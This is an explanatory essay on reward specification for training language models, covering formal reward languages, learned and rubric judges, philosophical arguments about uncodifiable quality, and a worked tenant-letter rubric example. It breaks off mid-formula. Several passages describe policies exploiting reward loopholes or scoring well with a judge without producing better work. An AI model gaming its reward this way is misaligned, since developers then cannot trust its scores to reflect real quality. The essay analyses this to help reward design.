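# Whether open-ended tasks need the most expressive reward languages

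## What a reward language is and what more expressive ones cost

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed it largely on games and simulated robots, and AI companies now also use it to train language models to write code, solve mathematics problems, give advice and draft prose. Somebody has to define what earns a high score. For a chess game or an arithmetic problem, the definition takes one line. For a letter of condolence or a review of the medical literature it takes far more, so developers mostly describe good work in ordinary language and have another model do the scoring. That method can express almost any standard, but hardly anyone can predict what it will reward. Whether developers have an alternative for open-ended tasks depends on what stricter notations can express and what drawbacks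 the looser ones have.

### How training uses a reward

The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that can make later rewards count for less. The system in training is the policy, a rule that gives a probability for every action in every state. If a run earns rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, its return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

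For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and the whole answer usually gets a single reward at the end. In a typical setup, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring routine rates each one, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. This happens too many times for a person to rate every answer, so the standard has to exist beforehand in a form that a computer can apply.

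The learning algorithm needs only the number that the reward function returns. As Donnelly and colleagues point out, it normally treats the function as a black box. It therefore handles a score from a word count the same way as a score from a panel of literary critics. The difference matters to the people who have to predict what training will produce.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the designer's problem with Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who only maximises reward. Alice must first decide what the task is and then find a signal that conveys it to Bob. The paper treats reward as a language for the second step, so a reward language is the notation Alice uses to express the task.

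### From word counts to open judgement

The simplest notations are patterns and counts. For example, a developer might give one point to a summary of at most 200 words that contains a date. Regular expressions, the search patterns found in most text editors, can express rules of this sort. Each one corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one symbol at a time and either finishes in an accepting state or doesn't. Such rules are easy to analyse because the number of states is fixed. To check whether two rules accept exactly the same texts, a program runs both automata side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other does not. The number of pairs is finite, so the search always ends, and if the rules differ, it produces a text that only one of them accepts. Before the policy has written anything, a developer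 can use the same method to check whether an empty answer passes, or whether a new rule accepts anything the old one rejected.

Reward machines extend the idea to sequences of events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines one by a set of states, including a starting, an accepting and a rejecting state; a set of propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step; a function that picks the next state from the current one and the propositions that are now true; and a function that assigns a numerical reward to each transition between states. In an example from *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. For a customer-service model, the machine might have four states: start, identity checked, refund paid and failed. Paying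 a refund straight from the start leads to "failed", and paying it after the check earns a reward of 1. Anyone can see from the list of transitions that no conversation earns the reward without the check.

Linear temporal logic expresses such requirements as formulas, with operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". One formula can say "no refund until the identity check", and □(claim → ◇source) means that every claim eventually gets a source. Programs can decide whether one formula implies another, though the time this takes can grow exponentially with the formulas' length.

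The machine relies on a labelling function to determine whether the identity check took place. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines this function as a map from each state of the environment to the propositions that hold in it. The function can be a lookup if there is a database to consult. When a learned model supplies the labels, proofs about the machine hold only if the labels are right.

Finite machines also cannot count without limit. Donnelly and colleagues note that ordinary reward machines can express only regular languages (the ones finite automata recognise), so no such machine can require, for every *n*, that a report citing *n* works list *n* entries at the end. Their extension stores values in memory. One of their specifications requires an agent that has moved north by some distance to move south by the same distance. However, the extended machine may have infinitely many states, so an exhaustive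 search through them may never finish.

So languages become less analysable by degrees as they become more expressive. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) gives the boundaries for grammars. Whether two grammars generate the same language is decidable up to deterministic context-free grammars, which can handle nested brackets, and undecidable beyond them. Whether one grammar's language contains another's is already undecidable for deterministic context-free grammars.

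A reward written as a general program can be any function a computer can compute. To reward a sorting function, a developer writes a test that runs it on fifty lists and compares the results with the correct ones. Much of the training on code and mathematics uses rewards like this, and is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program runs the model's code against unit tests, or compares the model's final answer with a known one, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

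No general method for analysing the reward can exist at this level. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a procedure could tell, for any reward program, whether it ever gives full marks to an answer without sources. For any program M, one could write a reward program that first runs M and then, if M finishes, gives every answer full marks. This reward program has the bad property exactly when M finishes, so the procedure would solve the halting problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. It is still possible to prove properties of particular programs, and short scoring scripts are often easy to understand. Caps on text length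 and running time also make the question finite, but the general method then amounts to trying every possible text.

A developer who cannot write the reward as a program can collect comparisons instead. People read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a network learns to give each answer *x* a score *r(x)* such that the probability of someone preferring *x* to *y* is 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) mentions a simulated agent that researchers trained to do backflips with a learned reward. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. The reward is now written as a list of weights, often billions of them. Once the weights are frozen, the reward is a fixed function, but a developer can learn almost nothing about which texts score high by reading them.

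A rubric is again readable text. For a letter to a patient, it might give three points for naming the next appointment and two for explaining the diagnosis without jargon, and subtract two for false reassurance. A model reads the rubric and the letter and awards the points. A person can tell from the rubric alone that the maximum score is five and that no points depend on whether the diagnosis is correct, but not exactly what will count as false reassurance. A rubric has no fixed meaning apart from the model that reads it, so a developer who switches to a newer judge changes the reward even if the text stays the same.

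At the most expressive end of the range, a holistic judge is given two letters and asked which is better. There are no written criteria to examine, so the verdict depends entirely on the judge's own standards. People who think quality in writing is hard to codify expect open-ended tasks to need this kind of judge.

### What the expressivity theorems prove

"More expressive" has an exact meaning in the theory of reinforcement learning. Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Suppose an agent passes through two situations and chooses action 1 or action 2 in each. Alice finds every combination equally good except choosing action 2 both times, which is unacceptable. No Markov reward can express this preference, because if switching from action 1 to action 2 in either situation alone doesn't lower the total reward, switching in both doesn't lower it either.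 Abel and colleagues also give algorithms, fast enough to be practical on small problems, that construct a suitable Markov reward for a task or determine that none exists.

Subramani and colleagues widened the comparison to 17 formalisms for stating an objective. They say one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. Five of the formalisms, including reward machines, linear temporal logic and the long-run average of reward, can each express a ranking that none of the other four can.

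A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a run, so it cannot rank three fixed courses of action first, second and third. Reward machines can, but they cannot express an absolute "never", because a tiny change in the policy always changes their score by a tiny amount. Suppose that at each step of an endless run, a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something forbidden. It will almost surely do it at some point, so the formula "always avoid this" gives it the value 0, while a policy with no such chance gets 1, and no reward machine can reproduce that jump. The long-run average does not depend on anything that happens only near the beginning.

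Only some of this carries over to written answers. The state in language-model training already contains the whole text so far, so a Markov reward can depend on all of it, and Alice's two-choice puzzle disappears. Answers are also finite, and over finite sequences reward machines can state everything that linear temporal logic can, as *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* points out. Under any cap on length there are only finitely many texts, and a finite automaton can accept any finite set. A regular expression could in principle list every good condolence letter of under 500 words, but nobody could write it. The expressiveness that matters for open-ended work is therefore what a person can state at manageable length, which the theorems don't address.

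One of their limits still applies. Subramani and colleagues prove that a score for each run, averaged over runs, cannot express the aim of producing some result at least half the time, with no preference for exceeding half. A judge that reads one answer at a time gives this kind of score. However capable it is, it cannot enforce a clear instruction such as "at least half of the poems should rhyme, and more than that makes no difference." The developer would have to score poems in groups.

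Subramani and colleagues did not assess how hard each formalism is to train on. They suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. If so, these formalisms would have a second drawback besides being harder to analyse.

### Choosing the weakest notation that will do

Web designers have debated the same trade-off. In *The Rule of Least Power*, written for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) advised authors to use the least powerful language suitable for the purpose. If a site publishes weather data in a plain declarative format, any program can tabulate or average it. If the data is inside a Java applet, the only way to find out what it means is generally to run the applet and watch. They also warned that the language must be powerful enough for the problem, because clumsy workarounds for a language that is too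 weak also make the result hard to understand.

Practitioners complained about this patching. *The Principle of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), an editors' draft, records a comment from a reader, Bill de hÓra, that designers constantly have to add power to languages they deliberately made weak. Roger Cutler of Chevron, who had given up on the rule, reported that the scope of a project tends to creep until people either use very obscure constructions or redo the work in a full programming language. Berners-Lee (2006) replied that the common theme was to keep information analysable. Kay (2012) objected that good designs need room for requirements that nobody has yet. A developer who rewards good writing with a list of banned phrases has the same problem when the list needs exceptions, and then exceptions to the exceptions.

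Robie (2006) shared the goals of simplicity, predictability and ease of analysis, but argued that minimising power optimises the wrong thing. Those benefits "just happen to be found" in some less powerful languages, Robie wrote, while other weak languages are complex, hard to read and dangerous. Hours later, Mendelsohn (2006) defended the rule on the same mailing list, in a message to another critic, Pat Hayes. Mendelsohn wrote that, under the finding, authors should weigh the risk of using a powerful language but use one if they need it, and that the finding was not a claim that powerful languages are bad.

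That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Robie's point, which is half right. Readability does depend on design, since a machine can fully analyse a three-thousand-character regular expression that no person could realistically follow. But the guarantees come from limiting what the language can express. Equivalence of finite automata is decidable because there are finitely many states to search, and a language that allows arbitrary computation loses that guarantee however well designed it is. A weak reward language therefore makes certain proofs possible, but it must also be well designed for a developer to know which proofs to ask for.

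Sassaman and colleagues argue for weak languages on security grounds. For software that receives messages from strangers, they treat the set of valid messages as a formal language and the code that accepts or rejects them as its recogniser. If a format is so rich that recognising it is undecidable, no amount of testing will find all the holes. They conclude that designers should keep the format as simple as the job allows and the parser no more powerful than the format needs, because an attacker can use any spare computing power. They see the same effect in intrusion detection, where richer models of malicious behaviour make it harder to establish what the detector accepts.

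A reward function is in a similar position. Its input is whatever the policy writes, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including loopholes. RLVR setups commonly follow the advice in one respect, by requiring the final answer in a fixed place and format so that a simple comparison can check it. The analogy fails on substance because the designers of a network protocol can specify which messages are valid, while nobody has a comparable specification for good advice. Even a perfect check on the form of an answer can therefore fail to measure its quality.

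### Definite verdicts and opaque ones

Hayes (2006), in *Re: Rule of Least Power*, complained that the W3C's document conflated how much a language can compute, how much it can express and how accessible it leaves information. Ranking languages by each of these gives different orders, since some very inexpressive languages can carry out any computation. Hayes (2006) added in a second message that the document made a good point in the wrong terms.

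The complaint applies to rewards as well. It is tempting to line up the notations from word counts to holistic judgement and assume that trustworthiness falls as expressiveness rises. A unit test breaks the pattern. It is a general program, in a language for which Rice's theorem excludes any complete method of analysis, and yet its verdict on a particular piece of code is definite. Provided the test is deterministic, anyone can run it again, get the same result and trace the line that failed. (Whether passing the test means that the code is good is a further question. The test is a proxy, and code can pass it and still be wrong.)

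A narrow judge breaks the pattern in the opposite way, because its question is limited but no one can follow in detail how the neural network answers it. A developer can see exactly what "Does this letter name the date of the next appointment?" leaves out, but the wording doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It does make the answers easier to check. Human readers will mostly agree on whether the date is there, so a developer can compare the judge's answers on a few hundred letters with theirs and count the errors. Readers disagree about "Is this a good letter?", so the developer has a much weaker standard for counting errors. Even for the narrow question, the error rate describes only existing letters, and the policy will write different ones as it trains.

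## The two positions and what each has to show

Readers who disagree about whether a letter is good may still be noticing something real in it. Several philosophers have argued that people judge such qualities well without being able to turn them into criteria. Their work gives the best case for the judgement position, which holds that open-ended tasks should go to a holistic judge. The verification position holds that exact checks and narrow judges together capture most of the value. It draws mainly on AI engineers who have noticed that models improve fastest where a program can check the results. The philosophers weren't writing about rewards and the engineers don't discuss the philosophers, so it takes some work to find where they disagree.

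### Qualities that no list of features secures

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) distinguished remarks about art that take only normal eyes and intelligence, such as that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved, from remarks that also take taste, such as that it is delicate. By taste he meant an ability to notice things rather than a personal liking. The delicacy depends on the colour and the curve, since a critic can point to them as the reason for it. But no list of such plain features, however long, forces anyone to agree that the vase is delicate.

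That claim is stronger than it looks, because Sibley compared delicacy with concepts that are themselves loose. "Intelligent" has no strict definition, but being good at chess can only count towards it, and after enough facts of that kind nobody can deny that a person is intelligent. A contract exists if there is an offer and an acceptance, unless something like fraud or duress defeats it. Delicacy doesn't follow even these looser rules. Pale colour, slimness and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but they are just as typical of insipid ones. Regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous. Sibley also denied that the difficulty comes from a shortage of words or from complexity. Even if every shade and curve had a name, a list of them would not settle whether something is delicate.

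Plain features can, however, rule a quality out. For example, a painting that consists only of a few very pale bars on a pale ground cannot be garish. On this account, exact checks in a reward might reliably detect certain failures in a piece of prose, even if none could show that the prose succeeds.

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) makes a parallel claim about conduct. A kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations call for, which includes seeing when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings. If they tried to write this sensitivity down as a code, however subtle, "cases would inevitably turn up in which a mechanical application of the rules" would seem wrong to them. Concern for a friend in trouble can explain why someone skips a party, but no ranking of concerns fixed in advance can determine when friendship should come first. People teach this sensitivity with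 examples and an "and so on", and rely on the learner to understand how to continue.

McDowell argued that judgement without a formula is no more arbitrary than arithmetic, because in both cases our confidence that people will go on in the same way rests on a shared sense of what counts as the same. He used Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, gets everything right up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008. Any finite run of correct answers is compatible with this happening later.

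This defence is awkward to use on behalf of holistic judges, because a neural network with frozen weights is itself a mechanism that maps texts to scores. If mechanical application always goes wrong somewhere, the network will go wrong somewhere too. The argument does favour teaching by example over teaching by rule, and a judge trained on people's comparisons has been taught roughly that way. But the judge may still depart from people's judgments on new cases, and McDowell's pupil shows why a good record so far doesn't rule this out.

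### What experts cannot write down

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, offered a reason why criteria stay unwritten: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps balance without knowing how. A medical student who has memorised the symptoms of a disease still can't diagnose it without practice at the bedside. Most descriptions of a familiar face would fit millions of people, yet an acquaintance could tell its owner from any of them at a glance. British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness. This is about as close as anyone has come to a rubric for faces, but Polanyi noted that the likeness could serve only as one clue among others.

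Polanyi's claim is weaker than Sibley's because it concerns what a skilled person can tell. Polanyi conceded that later study can identify some of the particulars, as when motion studies pick out some of the muscular acts in a skill, but held that such studies always remain incomplete. The claim also doesn't rule out learning from examples. Software trained on labelled photographs now recognises faces, although no programmer could have written down the features that distinguish them. An expert's failure to describe the reward is therefore evidence that the expert can't write it by hand, but not that it can't be stated at all.

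The closest of these arguments to reward design comes from university marking. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, examined schemes in which a marker scores an essay on several criteria, multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds them up. A rubric reward uses the same arithmetic. Markers using such schemes find that an essay they consider brilliant is not outstanding on every criterion, while another that does well on all of them is mediocre. They can't always name the missing quality. Markers may also agree on a grade but disagree about the criteria behind it. When the total doesn't match their overall impression, markers commonly adjust the criterion scores quietly until it does.

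Sadler traced these troubles partly to the lists. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while one collection assembled from such lists had more than 50, so any list of usable size leaves most of them out. Some qualities may be impossible to put into words. The rest of the trouble comes from adding up the scores. In a sum, polished presentation can make up for barely addressing the question. A sum also leaves out any extra value that two qualities have together. Six criteria have 15 possible pairs and more than 40 larger combinations.

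A developer can fix some of the arithmetic with a short program, such as one that gives no credit unless an answer addresses the question. Sadler described threshold rules like this. Fixing a list is much harder when nobody can name what is missing from it.

Sadler developed the observations in conversation with academics, who recognised them from their own marking, but gave no figures for how often each occurs. Sadler also concedes that formulas have sometimes matched or beaten expert judges, and that in some settings equal or even random weights worked almost as well as carefully fitted ones. The article accepts that for some technical tasks, such as designing a solution method that has to be correct, efficient and robust, the criteria cover everything "quality" means. It also acknowledges long-standing faults in holistic marking, where a mediocre essay suffers if it follows several excellent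 ones and knowing the student affects the grade. *You can see the quality in front of your eyes*, another work on academic standards, finds that formal, written accounts of standards describe actual marking poorly, but that accounts relying on interpretation don't meet the demand for reliability, transparency and fairness.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face the same choice, between rules and standards. Exact checks are rules, and a holistic judge applies something like a standard. A rule settles its content in advance, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour does. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves much of its content for a court to decide afterwards. Drivers can predict how a court will apply the speed limit, but the limit permits driving at 50 in thick fog. The duty of care covers fog without mentioning it, but leaves some uncertainty about what it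 requires.

Nay (2023) argued in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* for giving AI systems goals as legal standards, because nobody can list the right action for every situation, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee every contingency. Nay's example is an AI that manages retirement savings. It takes enormous risks if it is told to maximise expected wealth. Changing the goal to maximising the chance of a comfortable minimum fixes that problem but creates another, because the AI then accumulates assets that the client can't sell without collapsing their price. A human adviser's fiduciary duty to act in the client's interest rules out both failures.

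The proposal depends on how well a model understands the standard. Nay tested this on thousands of questions built from US court opinions about fiduciary duties. OpenAI's newest model at the time got 78% right, its previous release 73%, and a model from 2020 only 27%, which was worse than guessing. Those systems are long out of date, but the spread illustrates the earlier point about rubrics, that the same standard amounts to a different test depending on which model applies it.

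Rules leave room for interpretation too. Nay describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When run on the same driving data, the programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. The programmers had interpreted the law as they wrote the code, just as a developer interprets "cites its sources properly" when turning it into a script. But the script fixes the interpretation, so someone can find the line where two scripts differ.

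Moral philosophy has a position between these. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* describes W. D. Ross's view that general principles best capture everyday morality, provided they are defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override them. A rubric works in much the same way if a judge may weigh its items against one another. McDowell would reply that all the difficulty lies in the weighing.

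### The argument from verification

Checking a completed sudoku takes much less time than solving one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei generalised from cases like this and predicted that the ease of training an AI system on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei gave five conditions for verifiability: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check tracks quality as closely as possible, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. Preparation can make a task easier to verify. With an answer key, anyone can check a competition problem at a glance, and a good set of tests does the same for code.

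Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that traditional software automated what programmers could specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify, because training lets a system practise. To practise, the system must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one.

Both described limits that apply to open-ended work. Wei observed that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and that a diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test. Karpathy listed creative and strategic tasks among those where progress lags and depends on what a model generalises from other training or picks up by imitation. *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, a response on O'Reilly's site, welcomed the emphasis on verification but warned that it could be harder than training the models.

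Neither Wei nor Karpathy holds the verification position in full. They argue that checkable tasks can be learned through training. To extend this to advice and prose, one has to add that such work contains checkable parts and that those parts account for most of its value. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, partly supports the first claim by pointing out that verification can happen at several levels of a problem, including its subproblems. Wei's essay shows how this might work. Checking the whole essay is slow, but a program can confirm almost instantly that a quoted sentence appears in the source, and a narrow judge can assess whether the source supports the claim next to it.

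A set of narrow questions can meet most of Wei's conditions. People largely agree on the answers, a model gives them in seconds and in bulk, and the number of yeses ranks the outputs. The fourth condition, that the total should track quality, is doubtful. Sadler says a total of criterion scores often fails to do this. Both positions accept that narrow questions have answers, but they disagree about how much of an output's quality the answers capture.

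### Three meanings of "require"

The claim that open-ended tasks require the most expressive reward languages could mean three different things:

- **Representation:** no weaker language can represent the intended standard at all.
- **Authorship:** a weaker language could represent it, but nobody can write the statement.
- **Training:** whatever people do manage to write in a weaker language, training on it produces bad work.

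The representation claim is false for any fixed way of scoring texts up to some maximum length. As noted earlier, a finite automaton can accept any finite set of texts, and it can also give each text its own score. It needs one state for every possible beginning of a text. Each new word moves it to the state for the longer beginning, and the state in which the text ends has a score attached. This works for the verdicts of a holistic judge or an ideal critic, and for preferences between pairs of texts, since there are finitely many pairs. If a judge's scores vary at random, the automaton can store their averages.

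Even Sibley's view is compatible with this. Sibley thought that a work's delicacy might depend on a unique combination of details. The table has a separate row for each combination, so it works without a principle for working out the next verdict.

The table is useless in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible 500-word texts has about 2,350 digits, and somebody would have to supply a verdict for each text. The dispute is therefore really about length and authorship.

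Less expressive languages often need far longer descriptions to state the same rule. For example, a rule might forbid 200-word texts whose second half repeats the first. A program can compare the halves in one line, but a finite automaton has to store the entire first half in its state, so with a 50,000-word vocabulary it needs a separate state for each of the 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible first halves.

But a stronger language doesn't shorten everything. There are 2ᴺ ways to divide N texts into good and bad, but fewer than 2ᴸ statements shorter than L bits. So in any language, fewer than one in a thousand of those divisions has a statement more than ten bits shorter than the full N-bit table. Nearly every conceivable standard is therefore as impractical to write in English as in regular expressions. The standards people hold must be unusual, since people learn them from a modest number of examples.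 We can't determine by reasoning alone how briefly those standards can be stated, or in which notation.

A rubric may fit on half a page, but only because its reader supplies the rest of the meaning. Freestone, in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, notes that everyday language needs few words because context fills in the meaning, though this leads to misunderstandings, whereas programmers must spell everything out. The full statement of a rubric reward therefore includes the judge. At two bytes per weight, a judge with ten billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes, which is far smaller than the table but far too long for a person to write. Holistic judging avoids this problem because a training process produces most of the reward.

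The authorship claim also depends on who is writing. Sibley's critic and Polanyi's cyclist are trying to put their own skill into words. A language model could instead draft hundreds of candidate checks for a developer to compare with expert verdicts, and the philosophical arguments are little help in predicting how well this would work.

The training claim matters most to a developer, and it is largely independent of the other two. A dozen rough checks might train a model to write better condolence letters even if nobody ever writes down what makes one good. Conversely, a reward that agrees closely with experts on existing letters might stop agreeing with them once a policy starts optimising against it. The judgement position needs the training claim to be true of exact checks and narrow judges, and it also needs holistic judges to do better under the same optimisation.

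### Facts that are not in the text

Some disputes about expressiveness are about information. Economists call information verifiable if a contract can refer to it and a court can enforce the terms. *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the example that people can insure against rain tomorrow but not against feeling discouraged tomorrow. Better drafting wouldn't make the second contract enforceable, because the court would still have no way to find out how the person felt.

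Rewards have the same limit. Suppose 100 people describe the same back pain in the same words, all get the same advice, and 70 of them recover. A reward computed only from the question and the answer must give all 100 cases the same score. If recovery counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the score with the smallest average squared error is 0.7, and that error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Even the most expressive language can't reduce this error using the same inputs, whereas a one-line program with access to the follow-up records makes no errors.

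Training on the text alone could still work. The policy also receives only the question, so it would learn to give the best advice on average if each answer earned its true average success. A score of 0.7 would then be enough for training. But the 0.7 isn't in the text either. Someone had to follow up the patients, or a judge had to learn the figure from the medical literature. A more capable judge may score advice better because it has more medical knowledge, which is unrelated to the range of standards its notation can express. For Wei's bison diet, there may be no figure to learn until somebody has run the trial.

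Kim makes the same separation when distinguishing two sorts of verifiable problem. Some coding tasks come with all the tests needed to check an answer. Competition mathematics can be checked in training because the scoring routine has the known answers, which are privileged information. Several apparent needs for a richer reward language are better understood as needs for privileged information: a reference answer, a database of sources, or a record of what happened next.

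### Whether Sibley rules out a good approximation

Sibley's argument concerns sufficient conditions, which can't have exceptions, but a reward can be useful even with many exceptions. Sibley described a person without taste who relies on similarly imperfect rules for delicacy, worked out by observation and shrewd guessing. This person "might frequently say the right things", although a slight change in an object could upset the calculations at any time. Sibley added that the person might as easily have been wrong as right, which is hard to reconcile with being frequently right. The underlying complaint is that the person guesses at delicacy and never sees it. That is a fair reason not to praise the person's taste, but a reward only has to rank work well enough for training to improve it.

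The remark about slight changes is the more serious objection, because a policy in training makes such changes all the time. A rule might call vases delicate if they are pale, slim and curved, and agree with people about 90 of every 100 vases in a museum. A system trained on the rule will learn to produce vases that pass, but insipid vases with the same features pass too, and we can't tell from the museum result how many of the new vases will be delicate. Agreement on existing work is therefore weak support for either position, since the holistic judge is also an approximation whose agreement with people developers have measured on existing work.

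Sibley's argument is easier to avoid with narrow judges than with exact checks. It concerns the step from plain features to qualities that take taste to notice, but a developer can ask a narrow judge "Is the ending sentimental?", and "sentimental" is on Sibley's own list of aesthetic terms. Sibley allowed that one aesthetic description might occasionally suffice for another, as when a dictionary defines "handsome" as beautiful with dignity, and he expressly set aside whether qualities such as balance add up to a good work. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a rubric made of aesthetic questions. However, the judge then needs taste, and readers will disagree more about whether an ending is sentimental than about whether a letter contains a date. If most of the useful questions turn out to be aesthetic, the verification position is technically correct but gives up much of the reliability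 that made narrow questions attractive.

### What evidence would favour each position

Sadler proposed a stringent test for a set of criteria. The set passes if nobody can find, create or adapt either an outstanding piece of work that falls short on some criterion or a piece that is strong on every criterion but still not good. Reinforcement learning does much of the search for the second kind of work automatically, because it looks for whatever scores highest. Outstanding work that scores badly is harder to find this way because training steers the policy away from it, so people have to look for it themselves.

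The verification position is only that exact checks and narrow judges provide "most of the value", so testing it requires a way to measure their share. One could train three copies of a model for the same time: one on unrelated tasks, one with exact checks and narrow judges, and one with a holistic judge. Experts who had no part in designing the rewards would then rate the outputs without knowing which copy wrote them. If the copies average 50, 67 and 70 points respectively, the checks and narrow judges produce a gain of 17 points, or 85% of the 20 points gained with the holistic judge. Similar results across different kinds of writing would favour the verification position, and more so if the gap between the second and third copies shrank as developers added criteria.

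The judgement position would be stronger if the gap stayed wide however many criteria developers added, and if experts kept rejecting work that met them all. The holistic judge's lead would also have to last as training continued. If it appeared early and then vanished, that would suggest the policy had learned to get high scores from the judge without producing better work.

Expert ratings are also limited by how often experts agree with each other. If two experts choose the same letter from a pair only 70% of the time, a reward that agrees with either of them 70% of the time may already be doing as well as a third expert would, and the ratings can't show whether it has missed anything deeper. For advice, the better measure is what happened to the people who followed it.

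## Splitting a task into exact checks, narrow questions and a remainder

A developer has to build a reward from exact checks and narrow judges before anyone can measure how much of a task's value they provide. The developer first lists what good work on the task requires, then writes code for the requirements that code can settle. Next, the developer writes yes-or-no questions for the requirements that a reader can settle by looking for a single thing, and finally names whatever is left.

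For example, suppose a tenants' service wants a model to write a letter of advice, in under 300 words, to Ana Reyes, who moved out of her flat on 1 May. It is now 10 June, and her landlord has kept the whole $1,200 deposit for unspecified "cleaning and repairs". Under the law given in the prompt, a landlord has 30 days to return a deposit or send an itemised list of deductions, and a tenant who gets neither can go to the small claims court. Reyes has dated photographs of the empty flat, but she needs a reference from this landlord. The letter must open with "Dear Ms Reyes" and include her case number and the service's phone number.

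### Sorting the requirements

Part of the list comes straight from the request. The rest takes knowledge of how such letters go wrong, which Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) collected automatically in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had small models write answers of varying quality to each instruction, then had a larger model use those answers to list the ways a response could fail. Training on these checklists raised the rate at which a small model met every constraint in FollowBench, a test of following complex instructions, from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training on checklists the larger model wrote from the instruction alone raised it only to 72.8%.

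Code can check four requirements of the Reyes letter: the word limit, the greeting, the case number and the phone number. A narrow judge has to check what the letter says about 31 May, the date by which the landlord had to act. A search for "31 May" would wrongly reject "the deadline passed at the end of May" and wrongly accept "you have until 31 May".

The main choice in writing questions is how finely to split them. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) recommends splitting until each criterion contains exactly one requirement that can fail on its own. "Mentions the missed deadline and recommends a written request" contains two such requirements, so it becomes two questions. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that a question should contain the facts needed to answer it. For example, it should say "31 May" instead of "the correct deadline",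 so that the judge doesn't have to work out the date.

Splitting a task more finely does not always improve grading. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a finding that on tasks where completeness matters, judging the whole answer with a detailed rubric works better than judging one item at a time, because splitting makes large omissions harder to notice. Splitting also changes the weights. If a developer breaks one question worth 2 points out of 15 into four questions worth 2 points each, that topic's share of the total rises from 13% to 38%, although it matters no more than before.

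The letter ends up with seven questions, listed in the table below. The remainder is harder to define. It includes whether the pieces of advice fit together, whether the urgent point comes first, and whether a worried reader would feel able to act. A developer should still write these down, because a holistic judge needs criteria and some of them may later turn out to work as narrow questions.

### Fixing the specification before training

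In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure for about 13,000 prompts covering instructions, writing and decisions. They built the criteria and checks from the prompt alone, before training, so the same standard applies to every answer to a prompt.

A small model first sorts each prompt into one of six types. The Reyes letter would count as decision support, for which the instructions favour criteria such as whether the analysis supports the recommendation and whether the reader learns what to do next. OpenAI's GPT-5 then writes the criteria. It gives a criterion a weight of 3 if failing it would seriously harm the answer, 2 if failing it would noticeably reduce the answer's usefulness and 1 if the effect would be minor. The instructions call for criteria that distinguish between acceptable answers, since a criterion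 that every answer passes provides no training signal.

Another model looks in the prompt for explicit constraints of eleven types, including length, required or forbidden words, opening text and list format. It turns each one into a Python function that uses only string matching, regular expressions and counting. A length limit on the whole text qualifies, but "at least 200 words in the main body" doesn't, because the function would first have to identify the main body. The system runs each function once on a test input, allows up to three rewrites if it fails, and discards it if it still doesn't work.

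That test shows only that the function runs. The instructions' sample function for "use numbered steps (1., 2., 3., etc.)" accepts any text with even one numbered line. The sample word counter recognises only letters and Chinese characters, so "$1,200" adds nothing to the count, and a letter full of dates and sums could exceed a 300-word limit and still pass.

During training, a judge model answers each criterion separately with yes, part or no, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The weighted average of these is the rubric score, s_r. The share of checks passed is the code score, s_c. In a separate call, the judge rates the whole answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubric, and dividing by 10 gives the overall score, s_g. The reward is

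R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α),

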